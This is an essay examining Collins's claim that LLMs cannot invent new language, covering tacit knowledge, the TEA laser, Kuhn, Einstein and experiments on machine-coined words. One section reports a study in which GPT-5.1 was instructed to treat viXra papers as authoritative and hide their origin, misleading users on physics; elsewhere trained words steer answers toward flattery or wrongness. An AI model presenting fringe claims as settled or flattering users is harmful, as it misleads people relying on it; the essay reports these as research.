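where M is the total mass, c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. For 1,010 solar masses this gives about 4.4 Hz. LIGO can measure almost nothing below 10 Hz because of vibrations from the ground. Two black holes of 30 solar masses each, by comparison, would reach about 73 Hz.

The later phases hardly change this conclusion. After the plunge, the black hole vibrates briefly at about 12 Hz. That is just inside LIGO's range, where the noise is still severe, and the vibration would be weak because the companion has only a hundredth of the black hole's mass. Rapid spin could raise the frequencies. If the black hole had 90 percent of the maximum spin and the companion orbited in the same direction, the inspiral would end at roughly 14 Hz and the vibration would be at roughly 21 Hz. Collins and colleagues slightly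 overstate the case when they write that LIGO "could not possibly" detect such a system, since it might detect a very nearby one. But LIGO would not see the ordinary inspiral that the prompt describes, and a physicist should have questioned it.

The prompt has another problem that they do not mention. A black hole of this size would swallow a neutron star whole, because its gravity would tear the star apart only deep inside the horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape, so astronomers would have no reason to expect a burst of radiation.

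The models' poor performance does not show that they lacked tacit knowledge. The formula is in textbooks and the limit on neutron stars is well known, so the models failed to apply what physicists had already written down. The instruction probably made this worse, because it presented the detection as a fact and asked for a paper. It would be fairer to ask both the models and physicists whether the detection was plausible. Collins and colleagues call the failure "perhaps, not so surprising", since writing the prompt took considerable expertise.

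### GPT-5.1 with ten fringe papers

For their main demonstration, Collins and colleagues used papers from viXra, a server for alternative physics whose name is arXiv spelt backwards. Two physicists, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, chose ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant very precisely but can't derive it from a more fundamental theory.

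The team uploaded each set to a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Without retraining the model, they instructed it to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to give references that would lead a user back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and uploading them and writing the instructions took a few more.

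The physicists then asked both the ordinary model and the fringe version simple questions, and two experts marked each answer out of ten. Their marks for gravitational waves were as follows.

| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Fringe version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7, 9 | 1, 0 |
| What are they? | 7, 9 | 0.5, 2 |
| Can they be detected? | 8, 9 | 1, 2 |
| Have they been detected? | 7, 6 | 2, 1 |
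| Has LIGO detected them? | 8, 7 | 2, 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |

The ordinary model averaged about 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. In the fringe version's answers, LIGO's signals were real but were waves in a field or in the vacuum, and did not come from the curvature of spacetime. An answer like this is more likely to mislead a reader than a flat denial that LIGO had found anything, because most of the facts around the mistake are correct.

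On the fine-structure constant, the ordinary model scored between 6 and 10, and the fringe version scored at or near zero. When asked whether a deeper law explains the constant, the fringe version answered yes and listed derivations from sphere packing, the golden ratio, knots in spacetime and chaos theory, among others. It presented these rival explanations as different routes to the same conclusion. The knot theory gives 136.85 for the inverse of the constant, whose measured value is 137.036. A physicist would regard that as a clear failure, because experimenters know the figure to better than one part in a billion.

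This demonstration shows that someone without access to a model's weights can easily make it present fringe physics as settled science, and that a user might not notice. That is a danger for people who rely on chatbots for advice. But the demonstration does not show that an unsteered model can't tell fringe physics from mainstream physics. The instructions prohibited the comparison that would have exposed the papers as fringe, and without those instructions the same model gave mostly good answers. A physicist told to write as a follower of viXra could produce something similar.

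Collins and Thorne have further evidence that unsteered models can reproduce a scientific consensus. In April 2025 they asked nearly twenty LLMs whether vaccines cause autism, and all said no. Several explained that the 1998 study behind the idea was fraudulent and that large studies had found no link. The models avoided the mistake Mbeki made about AZT. Collins and Thorne attribute this to agreement in the written record, perhaps with corrections by the models' developers. They expect LLMs to be much less reliable while scientists still disagree. This prediction is plausible, but neither the vaccine question nor the fringe demonstration tests it, because both concern matters that specialists have largely settled.

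### Can an LLM have tacit knowledge?

In *What Do Large Language Models Know*, Céline Budding argues from experiments inside a network that LLMs can have tacit knowledge. She adapts three conditions from the philosopher Martin Davies. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. A single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs about the same fact, so that the system has not just memorised separate sentences. Those inputs must also have something in common that leads them to the mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks failed the last condition because they represent a word differently in each context. Budding replies that an LLM need only represent similar inputs in similar ways.

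Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the weights of an early LLM called GPT-J so that, for example, it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After such an edit, the model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. This suggests that one mechanism produced the whole group of answers. Budding is cautious about this, partly because other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network could work just as well, so the experiments may not have located the mechanism.

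Budding's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks an LLM only repeats strings of words, but it does not answer Collins's objection about access. Even if an LLM has an internal rule for recognising papers that physicists ignore, it could only have learned that rule if its training text contained enough signs of which papers they ignore.

Experts' behaviour may contain more of these signs than their explanations do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked GPT-4o to work out how the experts decided what to say and to write this down as guidance. They then compared the result with guidance that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

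They then had 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics write replies. On a scale from 0 to 10, people without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. The guidance from the interviews reduced the gap to 0.43, and GPT-4o's guidance removed it. When GPT-4o wrote guidance without seeing the conversations, that guidance worked no better than the guidance from the interviews, so the examples of expert behaviour evidently mattered.

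The title claims more than the study found. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and ratings from eight human tutors served as a check on its scores. Compared with the guidance from the interviews, GPT-4o's guidance made the novices' replies clearly more caring but not clearly more useful. Collins could also say that this was relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but have not. Even so, the study weakens his case about Clapham's paper, because several of the eight reasons seem to be of this kind. Researchers could repeat the experiment with arXiv, using the moderators' past decisions in place of the tutors' replies, and see whether the resulting guidance helps a newcomer judge new papers.

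Hiroyuki Chuma and his co-authors respond to both Budding and Collins in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. They distinguish knowledge that the right question can bring out from knowledge that disappears when someone tries to make it explicit. A pianist who focuses on her fingers, for example, may lose the ability to play the piece. Their model is a computer memory that can keep an exact record of every step or rank different paths by confidence, but can't do both fully. They find that it has a counterpart to Budding's kind of tacit knowledge but not to the collective kind, so they leave judgements of value to human communities.

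Two of the four work for the company that sells a version of this memory, and a result about the memory does not settle what an LLM can learn. But their distinction raises a useful question about whether the physicists can put their sense of a bad paper into words without losing it. The 2014 survey suggests that they can for much of it. The respondents explained their reasons by email, presumably without becoming worse at judging papers. Collins concluded that knowing the experts' criteria should help outsiders make better judgements, and an LLM can now read those criteria too.

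### Listening to the physicists

The remaining difficulty is that physicists tell one another things they do not write down. Collins and Thorne concede that an LLM might join a group of gravitational wave physicists and learn from their conversations, but say it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. They also mention that people training a model could instead add parts of what the experts say by hand.

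Collins's experience with Clapham's paper suggests what the missing apprenticeship would provide. Collins could talk to specialists about their detectors, but he did not know which journals an ordinary physicist reads or what counts as a respectable career. An LLM has nearly the opposite background, since it is trained on text from across physics but has never belonged to a group of physicists. Much of what Collins lacked was general knowledge of the profession, and an LLM might learn more of that from text than it would of a small group's private opinions.

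Collins and Thorne would answer that a language model's reading is haphazard, whereas physicists learn in a particular order. Nobody knows how much the order matters for a machine, but the socialisation experiments they propose could be used to find out.

Some researchers are already trying to make LLMs members of a team. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) aims to design an agent that collaborates as a researcher on laboratory-scale experiments. The agent is meant to make judgements close to those Collins has in mind, such as which data to trust, when the apparatus needs calibrating and how an approach might fail. The paper reports that LLMs handle physics olympiad problems well but are far less reliable on open research problems. This supports Collins's view of present models, although the paper treats this as a weakness that better tools and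 ways of working might reduce. Others are working on speech. *Speak for Me* (2026), for example, is about giving LLMs the situational awareness they need to take part in a meeting.

A group could also give an agent access to the group's emails and messages, which Collins and Thorne count as spoken discourse between colleagues. Large physics collaborations spread over several countries depend heavily on email and video calls, so a computer could record much of their discussion without being in the laboratory. It would miss what people say over lunch, and physicists might be less frank if they knew it was recording them.

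A research group could test how much this matters by letting an agent follow its calls and messages for a year. Before anyone discussed a new paper, the agent and a new doctoral student would each predict whether the group would take it seriously. A second copy of the agent would do the same with access only to published work. If the first copy did much better than the second, it would have learned something from the group's talk that was not in print. If both copies did as well as the student, Collins would have to explain why the judgement requires membership.

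## The TEA laser and how scientists come by new language

Collins first saw how much scientists learn from one another in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories that were all trying to build a TEA laser. He still uses the case to explain how scientists come to talk about a craft skill and then write it down, so it is a good test of his premise that new science needs new language. The laser builders learned by talking to each other, but it is less clear that they needed new language.

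### A laser that nobody could build from an article

A carbon dioxide laser sends an electric current through gas and turns some of the energy into a beam of infrared light. Gas at higher pressure can give a more powerful beam, but the current then tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by sending the current across the beam in pulses too short for an arc to form. The result was the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin first ran one in early 1968, after people had told its scientists it could not work, and kept it secret for two years. A journal then rejected Origin's first article because a referee did not find it particularly interesting.

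Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories where their knowledge had come from. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one laboratory had sent someone to work at the other.

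Secrecy explains part of this. A member of Origin told Collins that an article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for a competitor to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask.

But even an open laboratory could not pass on everything, because its scientists did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a scientist from Origin recognised this only from his own experience. Other advice was too strict. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a laboratory that tried it found impossible. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from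 templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Two of the scientists had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. This is a problem for Collins's later theory that a person can understand a field fully by talking with its experts. This person may have understood the laser well enough to discuss it but left out something that only a builder would think to mention. If so, an LLM that learned from the builders' conversations would do better than one that had only read their articles, but it might still be a poor teacher.

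Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins admits that the field probably suited his argument unusually well. It was so new that hardly any of its craft had become part of a physicist's training. He also accepts that somebody could reinvent the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin in building a more advanced design. Personal contact was the usual way to get a working laser, but it may not have been the only one.

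### From a metal frame to a written explanation

The best-known detail of the case is the position of the capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it through the gas. The 1974 paper does not include this detail, but Collins and Thorne describe it in full. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so people working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. Collins told Physics Today that they ended up with something that looked like a laser but would not lase. People who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and their lasers could work.

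A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but not how long the wires are. The length matters because every wire has some inductance, which resists changes in the current. If L is the inductance of the lead and C the capacitance of the capacitor, the current takes roughly this long to reach its peak:

t = (π/2) √(LC)

A wire has an inductance of very roughly 1 microhenry per metre. With a capacitor of 0.02 microfarads, the current takes about 0.22 microseconds to peak through a lead one metre long, and about 0.07 microseconds through a lead of 10 centimetres. These figures are illustrative and ignore the rest of the circuit, but they show how a long lead slows the pulse and gives an arc more time to form.

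On Collins and Thorne's account, knowledge of the short lead spread in four steps:

1. A group found an arrangement that worked.
2. Visitors picked it up from the group's talk and example, and could copy it without knowing why it worked.
3. Builders came to understand the difference and to describe it in terms of inductance.
4. The explanation appeared in print, where a stranger could learn it.

The short lead was thus relational tacit knowledge until somebody wrote it down. Meanwhile, the builders were creating more such knowledge. To improve the laser, one team replaced a row of pins with fins and added wires to disturb the electric field. The laser worked better, but not for the reason the team had expected. A builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

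The case is good evidence that scientists can make something work before they can explain it, but it is poor evidence that new science needs new words. The physicist Oliver Heaviside had coined "inductance" in 1886, and Collins and Thorne concede that whoever invented the inverted mounting was probably already thinking about it. The other builders also knew the word but did not realise that inductance mattered for this piece of wire.

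An LLM might have done well here. A builder compared the skill needed to the "black art" of building radar transmitters, which suggests that engineers in another field already knew about such problems. An LLM trained on their textbooks could have warned against a long lead. It would have had more trouble with the fins and wires, since even the people who built them could not agree on an explanation.

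### What "new language" could mean

Collins's claim depends on what he means by new language, which could be a new word, a new use of an old word, or a new way of classifying things.

One example of scientists needing new words comes from Michael Faraday's work on electrolysis, in which an electric current breaks up a chemical compound. In 1833 he reported that the amount of chemical change is proportional to the quantity of electricity that passes. He disliked the usual word "pole" for the places where the current enters and leaves, because it suggested that they attract substances as a magnet's poles attract iron, which he thought was wrong. After considering pairs such as "eastode" and "westode", he wrote in April 1834 to William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar who had wide scientific interests and knew Greek well. Whewell suggested "anode" and "cathode", from the Greek for a way up and a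 way down, and then "ion" for the substances that travel to them. Some colleagues objected strongly, but Faraday told Whewell that they gave way when he cited Whewell's authority.

Parts of this story fit Collins's view. The words met a need that arose in research, two people who knew each other settled on them, and others then had to accept them. But Faraday had found his law the year before, using the old vocabulary, and Whewell did none of the experiments. Whewell needed only a good description of the problem to suggest words that chemists still use.

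"Inductance" kept its old meaning when the laser builders applied it to their leads. It is a more radical change when a word's meaning shifts. In his 1974 paper, Collins quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who pointed out that "time" does not mean the same in relativity as it did in Newton's mechanics. Winch also distinguished discovering a new germ from introducing the idea of germs. Discovering a new germ adds a fact to existing medicine, but the idea of germs gave doctors new questions to ask and new ways to diagnose disease. Winch thought that nobody could understand the idea apart from what doctors did with it.

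In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described revolutions as changes of paradigm, the framework within which a field works. From the 1980s he increasingly described them as changes of lexicon, the set of related terms scientists use to sort the world into kinds. Two kinds in a lexicon cannot overlap unless one contains the other. An animal can be both a dog and a mammal, for example, but not both a dog and a cat.

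Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, because both wander against the background of the stars, and they did not count the Earth. Copernicus counted the Earth as a planet, but not the Sun or the Moon. An astronomer could not add "the Earth is a planet" to the old system, because "planet" meant something that people on Earth see wandering across the sky. Several terms had to change together. Collins's claim is most plausible for changes like this one, since no single new fact stated in the old terms could have brought it about.

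Even so, the change of language can come long after the scientific work. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the heat radiation from a hot body by dividing energy into small "elements". Kuhn argued, though other historians disagree, that Planck did not yet believe that energy really comes in separate amounts. In Kuhn's account, Planck's "energy element" became the "quantum" over the next decade, as he and other physicists worked out what the formula implied. If Kuhn was right, Planck had the formula for years before anyone had the concept. That supports Collins's view that a community makes concepts, but it also means that Planck did an important piece of frontier science without the new one.

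In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison used the term "trading zones" for places where groups with different languages work together, because peoples who trade can agree on an exchange even when they disagree about what the goods mean. Physicists and engineers who developed radar during the Second World War had to build up something like a pidgin, a simplified language between groups that have no common one. One of its terms was "equivalent circuit", a simple circuit that behaves like a more complicated piece of equipment. Physicists understood it as shorthand for a calculation about electromagnetic fields, while engineers understood it as an extension of the tools they used for radio.

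Galison's account supports Collins's view that working together is important, but the radar pidgin developed between groups, which does not fit his picture of small, closed groups that make their own language. People who know more than one field can be especially valuable where groups meet. During the development of MRI scanning, surgeons took for a lesion what an engineer would have recognised as an effect of how the machine was being used, and it took someone who knew both physics and surgery to sort this out. An LLM has read a great deal about both. It would still need to know what the surgeons and engineers were looking at, but Galison's account does not require it to have grown up in either group.

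### Discoveries made in old words

Scientists have also made important discoveries without changing their language. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of where Le Verrier had predicted. The discovery did not change the meaning of "planet".

Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. He proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915 with new ideas of space and time. The two problems looked much alike in 1859, and nobody could have known then that Mercury's required new concepts rather than another planet. So scientists do not always need new language,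 though they may not know in advance when they will.

Collins would probably class Neptune as a puzzle within a settled science. This is reasonable unless he defines frontier science as science that needs new language, which would make his claim true by definition. His usual definition avoids this problem because it depends on how much scientists still disagree. The search for gravitational waves fits that definition, since physicists argued for decades about what would count as a detection. Yet they had been talking about gravitational waves for about a century when LIGO detected one in 2015, and their new terms were mostly for ways of reaching a decision. A "blind injection", for example, is a fake signal that a few people secretly add to the data to see how the rest of the team will judge it. Collins has in mind this kind of language, which a group invents for a problem of its own, but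 physicists didn't need any of it to say what LIGO had found.

Nuclear fission is a closer case. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms, so they hesitated to believe the result. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch talked it over on a walk and realised that the nucleus could split in two, like a drop of liquid. Afterwards, Frisch asked the biologist William Arnold what biologists call the division of a cell, and borrowed the word "fission". Meitner and Frisch gained something by talking, but they reached the idea with words they already had.

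In other cases, a new word does more than label a finished discovery. Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909 and deliberately avoided saying what a gene was made of. The word helped direct research for decades before biologists could say what it referred to. Collins is right that new language often matters in science, but the stronger claim, that new science always needs it, is false if "language" means words and their meanings.

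### Einstein's falling man

Tom Zahavy, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind who contributed to the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, agrees with Collins that LLMs cannot begin a new science, but does not think language is the reason. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he bases his argument on how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is applying a rule to a case to work out the result. Induction is finding a rule that fits many cases and their results. Abduction is inventing an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy thinks LLMs are good at induction and rapidly getting good at deduction, but have no mechanism for the kind of abduction that produces new axioms.

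In his view, induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory of gravity was already extremely accurate. Astronomers blamed its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, on a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because it needs axioms to start from.

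Einstein's breakthrough came in 1907, while he was writing a review of his earlier theory of relativity. He imagined someone falling from the roof of a house and realised that the person would feel no gravity. From this he developed the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small enough region. Zahavy describes the thought as a simulation of physical experience and quotes Einstein's remark that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought".

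Collins would put an LLM among physicists, whereas Zahavy would give it a simulated world to experiment in. He does not think a video generator would be enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos. The system would need to be able to intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable and seeing what happens to the people inside. DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments that a user can act in, is a step in this direction. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences.

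In one theory of discovery, the idea comes first, from one person's imagination, and language records it afterwards. If this is right, Collins is looking at a late stage of discovery. Einstein described his own thinking in much the same way, saying that he had to search for words afterwards, with some effort. The theory also conflicts with Collins's view that talk can make up for a lack of bodily experience.

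The falling man is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the physics of 1907 already implied most of what Einstein imagined. Newton's theory uses mass in two ways. Inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how hard it is to accelerate a body, and gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore accelerates at

a = (m_g / mᵢ) g

where g is the strength of gravity. Seen by a person who is falling at g, the body accelerates at

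a − g = (m_g / mᵢ − 1) g

which is zero if the two masses are equal. Loránd Eötvös had shown that they were equal to about one part in a billion, so any remaining acceleration would be around a hundred-millionth of a metre per second squared. Anyone with a textbook could have worked out that gravity seems to disappear for a falling observer, without imagining the fall.

Einstein decided to treat this fact about falling bodies as a principle that covers all of physics, including light and clocks. The sensation of falling does not lead to that decision by itself, since people had felt it for thousands of years without making it. The thought mattered to Einstein because he was trying to extend relativity to accelerated motion, and because Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicted with his earlier theory. Zahavy accepts that an AI might find conflicts of this kind in the scientific literature.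 He may still be right that physical intuition guided Einstein's choice, but the main evidence is Einstein's own recollection of his thinking.

No one has shown that an LLM could not have made the same choice. Asking a current model proves little, because its training data includes many explanations of general relativity. A fairer test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1907 and see what it produces, although having so much less training text might also make the model worse.

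Collins could also find a good answer in the history in Zahavy's paper. By 1912 Einstein had worked out a theory for gravitational fields that do not change with time, but he could not turn his intuition into a general theory. He asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help with the mathematics of curved spaces. Together they came very close to the right equations in 1913, then rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. Einstein published the correct ones in November 1915. The falling man had given him a starting point, but he needed another eight years, and other people, to turn it into a theory that physicists could use and test. Collins says in his essay that Kepler's laws were "established" and not simply discovered, and the same could be said of general relativity.

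This is a strong argument that a private insight is not yet science, but a weaker one about new language, because the mathematics Grossmann supplied already existed. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces of any number of dimensions in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published methods for calculating with them in 1900. Einstein needed someone who knew where to find this mathematics. An LLM could plausibly have done this part of the work, since Collins and Thorne themselves say that LLMs are becoming better than people at "librarianship".

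Collins could go further and say, as Winch does, that a language includes everything people do with it. On that view general relativity did need a new language, even though its mathematics was old, because physicists had to learn new ways of measuring and reasoning about space and time. This is probably the best version of his premise, but it changes what an LLM would have to do. Coining terms would not be enough, and might not even be necessary. The model would have to suggest something that other scientists found worth using in their own work, as the inventor of the inverted capacitor did with a metal frame.

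## Words coined by machines and words people take from them

Collins's headline says that LLMs cannot invent new language. Taken literally this is false, because an LLM can easily print a word nobody has used before. But such a word is no use to a science until people can do something with it, so it is better to test the claim as one about four abilities:

1. Producing a new word.
2. Attaching it to a distinction that does some work, so that people who know the word can notice or do something they otherwise could not.
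3. Having other speakers adopt it.
4. Having scientists adopt it because their research needs it.

Whewell's word "ion" met all four conditions. It named something Faraday needed to talk about, and chemists kept it because it helped them describe what they found. Researchers have tested whether machines can meet the first three conditions, but rarely all three at once.

### Coining Korean slang

Korean speakers coin words freely, often by shortening a phrase. *Gapbunssa*, for example, means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 Korean coinages and used them to test 21 LLMs. When a model was given the parts of a coined word, it usually combined them by the same method people had used, such as blending or compounding. The methods matched in 82 percent of cases in one comparison, but the commercial models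 produced the exact word only 37 percent of the time on average.

A second test is closer to Collins's picture of language as something groups make. Four copies of a model played members of an online community and talked, over twelve episodes, about something for which Koreans had invented a word. The researchers chose only invented words that the model could not define, and did not tell the copies to coin anything. Afterwards they asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a name as shared if at least two copies gave it.

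Agents that simply talked produced a shared name in 8 to 24 percent of sessions, depending on the model. Giving them personalities and a community's style of talking raised this to 38 to 84 percent, and adding a sentence that listed the ways of forming Korean words raised it to about 90 percent. With all this help, the commercial models of 2025 and 2026 produced a shared name in 65 to 100 percent of sessions, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

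Recent LLMs have the first ability, and small groups of them can agree on the words they coin. The experiment did not test the second ability, because the agents received a description of the concept along with their roles. Their dependence on prompting also supports Collins's argument, since he is interested in groups that notice for themselves that they lack a word. Physicists do not need to be reminded that English allows compound nouns. But people also rarely coin a word in a dozen conversations, and the researchers did not run the same sessions with people.

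### Training a word to stand for a concept

Another way to give a machine a new word is to train it. An LLM represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. They took 700 questions, added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and paired each with answers that had a chosen quality, such as being one sentence long. In the simplest version, training looks for the embedding e that makes the average of

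−log p(answer | question, e)

as small as possible. The rest of the model stays the same, so the new word has to carry everything the model learns about the quality. The team got better results from a version that also steered the model away from its usual kind of answer.

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 percent of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. Across seven qualities, including flattery and deliberate wrongness, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap.

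The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the one-sentence word. One of its suggestions was "lack". This seemed to make no sense, but when they asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer", its answers shrank to an average of 15.8 sentences. A recipe for tiramisu read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also worked on a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and his colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

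"New language" could include an old word with a new use, and here two models responded to a use of "lack" that no person had taught them. But both models are Google's and may have picked it up from similar training. It served no purpose for either model, so it is more like an accident of dialect than a technical term.

People made the trained words to give instructions to a machine. The researchers chose each quality, had a stronger LLM write the example answers and decided where in the sentence the new word would go. Gemma could read the new words but not write them, because its output was still limited to the old vocabulary.

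One of these words, which is more relevant to Collins's claim, stood for answers that are more probable under a stronger Gemini model than Gemma's usual ones. The researchers could define this quality by a calculation, but a reader can't tell from the definition what such an answer looks like. Gemma gave answers of this kind 67 percent of the time when the researchers used the trained word, and 28 percent of the time when they put five examples in the prompt instead. A word can thus stand for a distinction that one machine draws, that another can learn and that English has no name for. This would be a much stronger case if the machine had also picked out the distinction as worth naming.

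### Chess ideas without names

A machine did supply the distinctions in an experiment on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero is not an LLM, and it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or text. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in its network that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

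The researchers first searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that separated the plans AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that a second program could learn from examples. For each of these concepts, they picked chess positions in which it mattered most. The grandmasters tried to find the best move in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts.

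| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24 after the training. In one of the positions, AlphaZero puts a bishop where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. In one line of play, White can then give up the queen and still come out better, while the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The grandmaster who saw this position had played the bishop straight to its final square. That player found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four positions for this concept, and two out of four after the training.

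The numbers are small, and there was no control group. The later positions may have been easier. Because "correct" meant AlphaZero's move, the players may also partly have learned to predict its choices. Their comments suggest they learned more than that. After seeing the calculations, the same grandmaster explained why the provoked pawn would help White's attack and called the bishop move "clever".

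None of these concepts has a name. Schut and her colleagues write that passing on such knowledge may require new language, but that they "bypass this need" by relying on the players' ability to generalise from examples. The grandmasters learned in much the same way as visitors to a laser laboratory who copied the metal frame that held the capacitor. Collins could take this as support for his view that experts can pass on a skill before anyone has put it into words. He would find it harder to explain how the source could be a program with no place in the community of chess players. But chess is a closed space, and the grandmasters' decades of experience allowed them to see the point of an odd bishop move.

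### How groups of agents settle on a name

A word also has to spread. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted a game that researchers had already played with people. In each round, two agents chosen at random from a population of 24 each picked a name. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. Its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population, and it gained points only for matching its current partner.

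The populations nevertheless settled on a single name, whichever of four LLMs the agents ran on, and so did populations of up to 200 agents. However, the agents picked the names from a list of ten letters rather than inventing them, and the letters did not stand for anything.

The most useful result for Collins's theory is that populations of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on some letters more often than others, even though individual agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first turn. The preference arose from how the agents responded to one another's successes and failures. No individual agent controlled which convention emerged, which is a very simple version of what Collins says about languages.

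A more recent experiment let the agents make up their own words. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) considers robots exploring places such as the ocean under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, where they might find things with no name in any language. The researchers generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each round, two agents saw the same picture and each gave a word for it. If the words differed, each agent decided whether to keep its own, depending on how confident it was.

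With five agents and five pictures, the number of competing words first grew and then shrank. The first match came at round 35 and the last failure at round 165, and by the end every agent used the same word for each picture. Larger groups take longer to agree. Two agents needed about 16 rounds to agree almost completely on three pictures, while twenty agents needed about 4,570 rounds for ten pictures. Since only two agents play in each round, each agent made about 5 attempts per picture in the small group and 46 in the large one. The system also linked each invented word to the English words closest to the picture, such as "rock" or "creature", to give people some idea of what it meant.

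These agents had the first and third abilities, at least among themselves. But both agents in each pair looked at the same picture, so they never had to decide whether two different specimens were of the same kind. A biologist on Europa would have to decide this before a name was useful. Collins has this sort of decision in mind when he says that scientists must settle what counts as data.

Agents also talk to one another outside experiments. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that newcomers to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, described their arrival as "hatching" or "molting". These are existing words with a new use, and they name an event that matters in that community. But the site's name already suggests molting, so the agents may have taken the metaphor from people.

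### Words that people pick up from ChatGPT

People have adopted words from machines on a large scale, but the words already existed. The best-known is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than people did. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people have started to say such words themselves. It uses unscripted speech because writers may have pasted in a chatbot's sentences. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of podcast conversation.

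They first had ChatGPT's models edit texts written by people and noted which words became more common. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said each of these words if ChatGPT had not existed. For "delve", they took a weighted average of the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided. This average had risen and fallen with the frequency of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they used it to predict how often podcasters would have said "delve" in the months after the release.

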